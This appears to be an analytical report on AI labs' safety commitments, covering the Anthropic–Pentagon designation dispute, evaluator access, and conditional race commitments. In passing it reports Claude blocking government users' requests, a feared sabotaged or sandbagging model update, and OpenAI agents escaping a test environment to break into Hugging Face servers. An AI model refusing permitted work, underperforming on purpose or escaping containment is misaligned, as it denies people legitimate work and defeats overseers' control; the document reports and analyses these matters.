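| Notice to Anthropic | The government had to give notice before acting | Notice afterwards, with a chance to respond, was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The legal interpretations are compatible because the statutes use different words, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' views of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's public attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics, and on Michael's complaint that the company had become hostile in the press. The appeals judges thought the government excluded Anthropic because it refused the contract term.

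Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that the ruling leaves technology companies unsure which licence terms they can safely insist on. CCIA is a trade association and joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

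On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition when he wrote on 20 November, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force.

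### Is a supplier that can change its model a security risk?

The government argues that a military buyer can't fully inspect an AI model. Engineers can test how a model responds to thousands of prompts, but they can't read its weights to find every case where it might refuse an order. Michael warned in his memorandum of a "black box controlled by a hostile party". A supplier that thinks some lawful missions are wrong has a motive to train a model that performs badly on them, and the Pentagon might find out only in combat.

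A promise from the supplier would not remove this risk. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Soldiers might die before anyone proved a breach, and damages could not undo that. Buying a model once and never updating it would not work either, because the military can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", as the D.C. Circuit put it.

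The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) adds that Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow principles Anthropic chose, and that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Even if Anthropic's motives were noble, the Pentagon would still lack a function it needed. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials answer to voters for how the military acts, while a lab's executives do not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a mission-critical supplier should keep control over lawful military uses.

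Anthropic answers that it can't monitor, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and can only offer a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it. The government did not contest this evidence in California. It dropped its original claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and relied instead on the risk of a sabotaged update. The best-documented case of blocked requests involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

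Anthropic also points out that it stated its limits openly and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have declined to buy. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

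The government has a good case for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for the designation. In California it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so a competitor that signed the "all lawful uses" clause could alter its next model just as secretly. It was useful for the Pentagon to learn from Anthropic's refusal that the two might disagree about a future mission. But if the government punishes suppliers for raising such disagreements, others will hide their objections, and the Pentagon will know less about what its models might refuse to do.

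In response to the claim that a narrower remedy would have been enough, the D.C. Circuit said Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break because checking every contractor's every use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. That reasoning is fair for the Pentagon's own supply chain, but it can't justify a ban on unrelated business, and the government no longer defends that ban.

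### Who could hold up whom?

Each side depended on the other, so the four-part test for hold-up applies in both directions.

| Condition | Anthropic as the exposed party | The Pentagon as the exposed party |
|---|---|---|
| Specific investment | Moderate: vetting, certification and special models | Substantial: staff and contractors had built Claude into their systems |
| Gap in the contract | Yes: no settled terms for the new platform | Yes: no guarantee of what a future model would refuse |
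| New demand | Yes: accept "all lawful uses" within three days | No: Anthropic wanted to keep two existing limits |
| Costly exit | Only once the government threatened Anthropic's other business | Moderate: up to six months to replace Claude |

The Pentagon told Anthropic to give up a safety commitment and named the penalty for refusing. The public record of Anthropic's dealings with its cloud providers contains no such demand. The Pentagon's leverage did not come mainly from Anthropic's sunk investment in military work. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times as much.

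Without the threat, Anthropic could have left the contract with fairly small losses, and it had offered to leave. The government made leaving expensive by using powers that no private customer has. This is closer to coercion than to hold-up in the strict sense. The usual remedies for hold-up, such as a longer contract or a larger cancellation fee, would have protected Anthropic's military revenue but not its revenue from other customers. The most useful protection was a court that could block the penalty, and so far Anthropic has obtained such a block under only one of the two statutes.

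The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to need six months to replace it, but Anthropic had not used that dependence to extract anything new. Its two usage limits were already in place when the Pentagon granted it clearance and praised its work. Michael might reply that requiring a call for permission during an operation would have been a new demand. The evidence for this requirement is his own account of one meeting, and Lin found nothing in the record showing that Anthropic wanted control beyond the usage limits.

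The Pentagon's fear of later hold-up was still reasonable. The more its work depended on Claude, the harder it would have been to refuse a higher price or a new restriction in the next contract. A buyer would normally guard against this by keeping a second supplier ready and testing whether its systems could run on another model. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so the Pentagon could have done this before he made any threat.

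Anthropic kept the two limits, at least through November 2026, which shows that a lab can refuse a powerful government. It is less clear how many other labs could do the same. Anthropic had fast-growing commercial revenue and money for two lawsuits, but still gave up most of its other military restrictions during the negotiations.

### Voluntary testing agreements

Labs also let government institutes test their models before release, usually without payment or a binding duty on either side. Months after the Bletchley summit, most of the labs still had not given the access promised under the early British arrangements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed more formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5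 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

A government AI safety institute invests in specialist staff, secure computers and tests. Britain initially put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. Most of the tests would work on any lab's models, so no single lab could destroy their value by leaving. But only a few labs build the most capable models, and if all of them withdrew, the institute would have little to test before release. Private evaluators also depend on labs for access to models.

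A lab invests much less. It provides engineers' time and a few days or weeks in its release schedule, and risks a leak of confidential information. In return it gets free testing and sometimes expertise it can't buy. For example, only governments can legally test whether a model reveals classified knowledge about nuclear weapons. Either side can withdraw, and an institute that finds a serious danger generally can't stop the release.

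In the United States, the voluntary agreements outlasted a compulsory rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

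OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the renamed centre. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the administration's priorities. Both sides agreed to the change, and nothing public suggests that either used leverage to get it.

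Britain's institute, which the Conservatives founded in 2023, also survived a change of government when Labour won the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

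These agreements probably lasted because they required little of the labs and gave each new government information it wanted. They offer less assurance about what the institutes will test, since a minister can drop a subject without asking the people it affects.

The Pentagon dispute also showed that a quarrel with one part of a government can spread to others. After Trump's order, offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic to test Claude for nuclear risks, sent the company stop-work orders. Anthropic kept briefing agencies about Mythos that spring, so cooperation did not end. But a lab in a dispute with one department may hesitate to show its model's weaknesses to another, because the government could use that information in the next negotiation.

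## When reputation is enough to keep a promise

Labs keep many promises that no court would enforce, including most of their agreements to let government institutes test new models. Economists call such an agreement a relational contract, because each side honours it to preserve the future relationship. It can hold even when one side is strongly tempted to break it, as long as the relationship is valuable and likely to last and somebody would notice a breach.

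### Weighing the future against a quick gain

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler asked why sellers deliver good quality when buyers can't check it before paying. Suppose a seller makes one item a year, and a good one costs 10 to make while a shoddy one costs 6. At a price of 10, an honest seller earns nothing, so it has no future profit to lose and gains 4 by cheating. A seller that values next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's would stay honest if it earned about 0.21 a year, so buyers can trust it at a price of about 10.21.

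Rivals would normally compete that profit away. Klein and Leffler argued that they do so partly by spending on advertising and brand names, which become worthless if buyers stop trusting the company. The spending works like a deposit that the company forfeits if it cheats. A lab that spends years building a name for safety would similarly lose that investment if it broke its promises.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy extended this reasoning to dealings between and within companies in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). In their model, the value of a relationship is what the parties earn while they trust each other minus what they would earn if that trust broke down. A lab that could easily replace disappointed staff or partners therefore has less to lose by breaking a promise. Ownership also affects the temptation to break one. A cloud provider with another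 tenant waiting for its chips has more reason to break an informal promise of extra capacity than one whose chips would otherwise sit idle.

Let *G* be the one-time gain from breaking a promise, *V* the yearly value of being trusted, and δ (delta) the weight a lab puts on next year compared with this year. Next year's trust is worth δ*V* today, the following year's δ²*V*, and so on. The sum of these amounts is δ/(1 − δ) times *V*, so the lab keeps its promise if

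G ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × V

Suppose a lab could gain 30 by skipping the pre-release tests it promised, and being trusted is worth 5 a year to it. The table shows what happens if there is some chance each year that its reputation will stop mattering.

| Yearly chance that reputation stops mattering | None | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.71 |
| Value today of future trust | 95 | 29.5 | 12.4 |
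| Gain from breaking the promise | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Does the lab keep it? | Yes | Just fails | No |

A reputation with a 25 per cent chance of ending each year still lasts about four years on average, but it loses almost nine-tenths of its value. The promise then fails, even though the lab's character, its rivals and the cost of the tests have not changed.

### If the race ends soon

Reputation can stop mattering for ordinary reasons, such as bankruptcy. In AI, it could also stop mattering because many people expect one lab to win the race soon. A lab whose models could do its research might pull so far ahead that it no longer needed to recruit scientists or reassure investors.

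Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) possibly less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Someone who accepted these forecasts and thought the winner would no longer need anyone's trust could easily put the yearly chance above 25 per cent.

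A race also increases the gain from skipping the tests, because a lead of a few months is worth more near the finish. If that gain rose from 30 to 100, even a lab that expected its reputation to last would break its promise.

Reputation would be less effective at keeping a lab to its promises if everyone knew exactly when it would stop mattering than if the date were uncertain. If the year were known, nobody would trust the lab in that year. The lab would then have no trust to protect in the year before, so nobody would trust it then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present.

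But trust could also become more valuable each year as powerful AI approaches. A government deciding which labs may build such systems would presumably favour the labs it trusts. At a yearly risk of 25 per cent, the promise in the example would hold if trust were worth just over 12 a year instead of 5. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether governments will influence how the race ends, and people inside the labs disagree about that.

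### How quickly a lab pays for a breach

A lab can be punished soon after it breaks a promise. Staff can resign within days, customers can leave, and regulators can investigate. If a breach reduces the lab's payoff by 18 in the first few weeks, its net gain falls from 30 to 12, and even a lab that heavily discounts the future would keep the promise.

The Next Web (2026) describes further departures and team closures at OpenAI after the Superalignment team closed. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, 16 months after creating it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, later left too.

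These departures punish a lab less than they seem to. A researcher who works only on the promised safety project takes little revenue with her when she leaves, and the lab no longer has to give her compute. Her resignation may embarrass the lab and make recruiting harder, but it can also make the broken promise easier to abandon. A threat to resign is far more serious when it comes from the people who build the products. In 2023, such a threat by OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's firing of Sam Altman within days, though they were not defending a safety commitment.

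Customers seem to care less when a lab drops a safety commitment. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and still earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter from businesses, most of which could leave with little or no notice. They might react much faster to a leak of their own data, because it would harm them directly. In Klein and Leffler's model, bad quality hurts the buyers, but much of the harm from an undertested model would fall on people who aren't the lab's customers.

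Regulators can impose larger penalties than either group, but they are usually slower and can act only where a law covers the promise. None of them can punish a breach they don't know about.

### Would anyone notice?

Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers discover bad quality when they use a product and tell one another at no cost. Safety testing happens inside the lab, so outsiders may never learn that it was poor. A lab deciding whether to cheat will therefore multiply the value of the trust it could lose by the chance of discovery. If future trust is worth 95 and the gain from cheating is 30, the lab will keep its promise only if that chance is at least 32 per cent.

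Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from public evidence whether companies had kept the 2023 pledge. They covered 16 companies, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that followed the wording of the pledge, such as whether a company had external red-teaming or a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator it met, according to its own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

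The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because no company met more than two of the three indicators, so the five that scored above zero could not have raised the average above 21 per cent. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

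Every company reported what its flagship model could do, which also helps advertise the model, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. This is roughly what the theory of reputation predicts, since companies most thoroughly documented the promises that customers would reward.

But the scores measure disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company with excellent security may score zero because it fears that describing its security would help thieves. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Companies with no audio or image models passed the watermarking indicators automatically, and Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

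A low score is therefore poor evidence that a company broke its promise, and a high score is only fair evidence that it kept it. Staff and customers who can't tell whether a company broke its promise or just didn't report what it did can't safely punish it for either. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and suggest that companies might report their actions six months after signing.

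### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Someone with inside access to the lab can discover much more. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. In March, it examined the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers (METR, 2026). METR had the full text, including five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

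METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The company had argued, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent.

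Five respondents at first gave higher answers. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the people whose answers had been reassuring. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a negative one.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned to correct a miscount in the report, and METR published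 reviews of both the original text and the expected revision, so readers could still see the error.

METR sent Anthropic the finished reviews on 27 April. Anthropic had used the same survey in February to help decide that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold, and later that month it had removed the safety requirement attached to that threshold. The reviews improved the record but came too late to affect either decision.

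No outsider could have spotted the disagreement over Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

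Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because the company's central estimate was below two, but it left readers more reassured than the company's own analysts were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to the threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, so METR was checking Anthropic against a standard the company had recently rewritten.

Anthropic kept some control over what METR could publish about all of this.

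| METR's review | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| August report, misalignment | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| August report, automated research | Redact non-public information | METR describes any removals that mattered to its conclusions |
| Pace of research, published in November | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

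Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they called their review relatively lightweight. For its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more, including data on training compute and unreleased models, and Anthropic had far more to remove. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR was free to publish that conclusion and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence.

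Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but also convenient for a company with trade secrets. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's reputation instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR can displease the company without serious consequences.

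### What an evaluator stands to lose

METR has made a relationship-specific investment in Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR could use its general methods at any lab, but what it learned about how Anthropic calculates its internal benchmark index, or which teams keep which records, is of little use elsewhere.

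The other conditions for hold-up are only partly met. No publicly known commitment obliges Anthropic to renew METR's access, and only a few labs have models worth this much study, so losing access to one would hurt METR. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic threatened to withdraw access unless METR softened a conclusion, and METR published several unwelcome conclusions.

An evaluator that fears such a threat may hold back before anyone makes it, just as a lab may decline to invest when it foresees hard bargaining. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without their developers' knowledge. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR's need for good working relationships influenced the project's design. Companies could leave without the public knowing until they approved the release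 of their information. METR contested relatively few redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal editorial judgement, and METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator that didn't need future access might have published some of those claims and let the companies respond. The evaluator here faces the same calculation that is supposed to keep a lab honest, because it can lose years of access by publishing one finding.

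Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism of METR's authority is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's record later that autumn, when METR publicly disputed Anthropic's description of the speed of its own research.

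Anthropic has some reason not to abuse its position, because it also benefits from METR's good reputation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no shares in a lab and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that publicly quit would damage the arrangement's credibility. However, Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and each additional evaluator makes METR easier to replace.

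Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make safety claims clear enough for anyone to verify or disprove, so talk of auditing them is premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If she is right, an evaluator with full access to a lab may still be unable to tell whether it has broken a promise.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

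Evaluators also depend on employees, who know which questions to ask and which records exist. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the two sides disagree about why.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had done.

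Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

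Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Nobody outside the company has seen the policy, the messages or the investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on the answer. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who isn't sure what they are allowed to disclose may tell an evaluator only what a manager has approved. This caution lowers the chance of discovery, which must stay above 32 per cent for the promise to hold in the earlier example.

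METR maintained its relationship with OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, a safety lab, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Specifying the permitted grounds for redaction gives an AI company less room to exploit gaps in the contract.

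Altman pledged on 12 September to provide access equal to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall short of this pledge. METR's first assessment, for instance, covers a single training run. Outsiders could spot the gap within days because the pledge was specific and the terms were public. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

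Apollo's terms on conversations are stricter. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee who tells Apollo about a problem can therefore expect the public to learn at least that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but nothing in the terms Apollo has announced protects the employee.

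## Commitments conditional on what rivals do

A lab that promises not to release a model until its safeguards are ready will want to rewrite that promise as soon as a rival releases a similar model without safeguards. The lab can try to fill this gap in advance by promising to wait only as long as its rivals do, but someone still has to decide whether that condition is met.

### When "I will if you will" works

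Suppose two labs each choose whether to finish their safety work before releasing a model or to rush. The table gives lab A's payoff first and lab B's second.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both labs do best if both wait, but a lab that waits alone gets nothing. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* to A and rushing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). A therefore waits only if *q* is at least two-thirds. If each lab is only 60 per cent sure that the other will wait, both will rush, even though both would be better off waiting.

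With these payoffs, A doesn't need to make its promise conditional. If A convincingly promises to wait whatever B does, B gets 10 by waiting and 8 by rushing, so B waits too.

Suppose a lab that rushes alone now gets 12 instead of 8, because winning the race is worth more. If A promises to wait whatever B does, B will rush and A will get nothing. A does better by promising to wait if B waits and rush if B rushes, because B then gets 10 by waiting and 4 by rushing. The promise must bind A, which would otherwise be tempted to rush once B had agreed to wait.

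A must also find out in time what B is doing. B will wait if A has at least a 25 per cent chance of catching it rushing in secret. False alarms weaken B's reason to wait, because A responds to them by rushing, which leaves B with nothing. If A catches secret rushing half the time, B expects 8 from trying it, and waiting is worth less than that if A mistakes waiting for rushing more than 20 per cent of the time.

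### Two models of the race

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter the race, each spends a larger share on speed. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good.

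In this model, a firm can benefit from committing itself to slower, safer development because its rivals then slow down too. This is close to the first version of the table, where A's promise needed no condition. It suggests that a lone commitment can achieve something, but only if rivals believe it, and they have little reason to believe a commitment that a lab's board can amend within weeks.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) simulates promises that carry penalties. In the model, two labs race for a prize, and a lab that skips precautions works faster but may lose everything in a disaster.

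Suppose the prize is 100, and skipping precautions doubles a lab's speed but carries a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The model counts a prize won in half the time as worth twice as much. Apart from small running costs and revenues, two careful labs expect 50 each and two careless ones expect 40 each. A careless lab racing a careful one expects 80, and the careful lab gets nothing. Each lab therefore skips the precautions, although both would do better if both followed them.

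At double speed, this conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between 50 and about 83 per cent. Above that range, labs in the simulation learn to be careful without any rule. Below it, they do better as a group by taking the risk, so a penalty on all risky development would make them worse off.

Han and colleagues instead let labs promise each other to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both labs agree to it, and a lab that refuses faces no penalty. If a lab makes the promise and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A partner that does this also loses some speed. These promises led to good outcomes for society in all the short races Han and colleagues considered, but voluntary promises needed enforcement to be effective.

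That result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster takes away the careless lab's winnings but doesn't harm the public. If it also harmed other people, society would want caution at much lower levels of risk, and letting labs opt out would be harder to justify.

### Clauses that let a lab relax

Early conditional clauses allowed labs to lower their standards. From October 2024, for example, Anthropic's policy allowed this if a careless rival was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds.

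OpenAI included a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements. It first had to rigorously confirm that the situation had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

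Under both companies' clauses, the lab itself judges whether a rival has been careless enough to trigger the clause. A lab that wants to release a model benefits from deciding that the rival has, so mistakes will tend to favour weaker safeguards. OpenAI's version is somewhat easier to check because outsiders can test a model once it is on the market, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast about a model that nobody outside the rival company had seen. But OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the careless developer sets a low minimum if that developer has almost none.

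### Appendix A

Anthropic's current clauses instead add obligations when rivals are far behind or careful. They are in Appendix A of version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed |
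| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments for safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed |
| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

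A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, don't trigger either promise to delay, although Anthropic has separate safeguards for them.

Anthropic decides whether each scenario applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the final decisions about training and release. The policy says the company will often lack the information it needs and will have to use its "best judgment".

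In the first scenario, Anthropic is not bound by its promise if it is uncertain about its rivals' progress. Labs keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic could be well ahead without having clear evidence of it. The promise is also easier to end than to trigger, because it takes effect only when there is clear evidence of a lead but lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

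The second scenario is even harder to establish, because one secretive competitor is enough to rule it out. If Anthropic were 90 per cent sure about each of five competitors, and its doubts about them were unrelated, it would be only 59 per cent sure about all five.

The third is the easiest to check, since labs often publish their safeguards, but it is also the least demanding.

The high standard of proof is reasonable because a lab that wrongly believed it was ahead might delay and let a less careful rival overtake it. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from doubt about whether it is ahead, so it is likely to apply the clauses too rarely.

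Mowshowitz points out that Appendix A omits the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would carry on in that case if it thought its own precautions were sufficiently better. He also objects that Anthropic judges the strength of its own safety argument. He acknowledges that the obvious alternative, letting a government veto any model, is risky because it would give the government enormous leverage over the lab.

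### The threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic would meet its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. If a normal year multiplied effective compute (a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms) by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81, because it would bring two normal years' progress.

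On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic announced in an amended share-sale filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because the first was about one model, while the second rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

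The decision may have come late. In its original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. METR thought that models from July, almost four months earlier, might already have crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

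Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it considered itself "in the lead" under Appendix A. In the filing, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The clause requires a highly capable model that exists or is imminent, but Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. The finding was that the company as a whole had met the threshold, although no current model had, so it is unclear whether duties tied to highly capable models have begun. One of those duties is a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model.

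The other half of the condition was probably not met. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". If "soon" includes the next few months, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Anthropic had asked METR to leave out information that could accelerate other developers, which suggests it thought it knew something they did not, but this is far from clear evidence of a significant lead.

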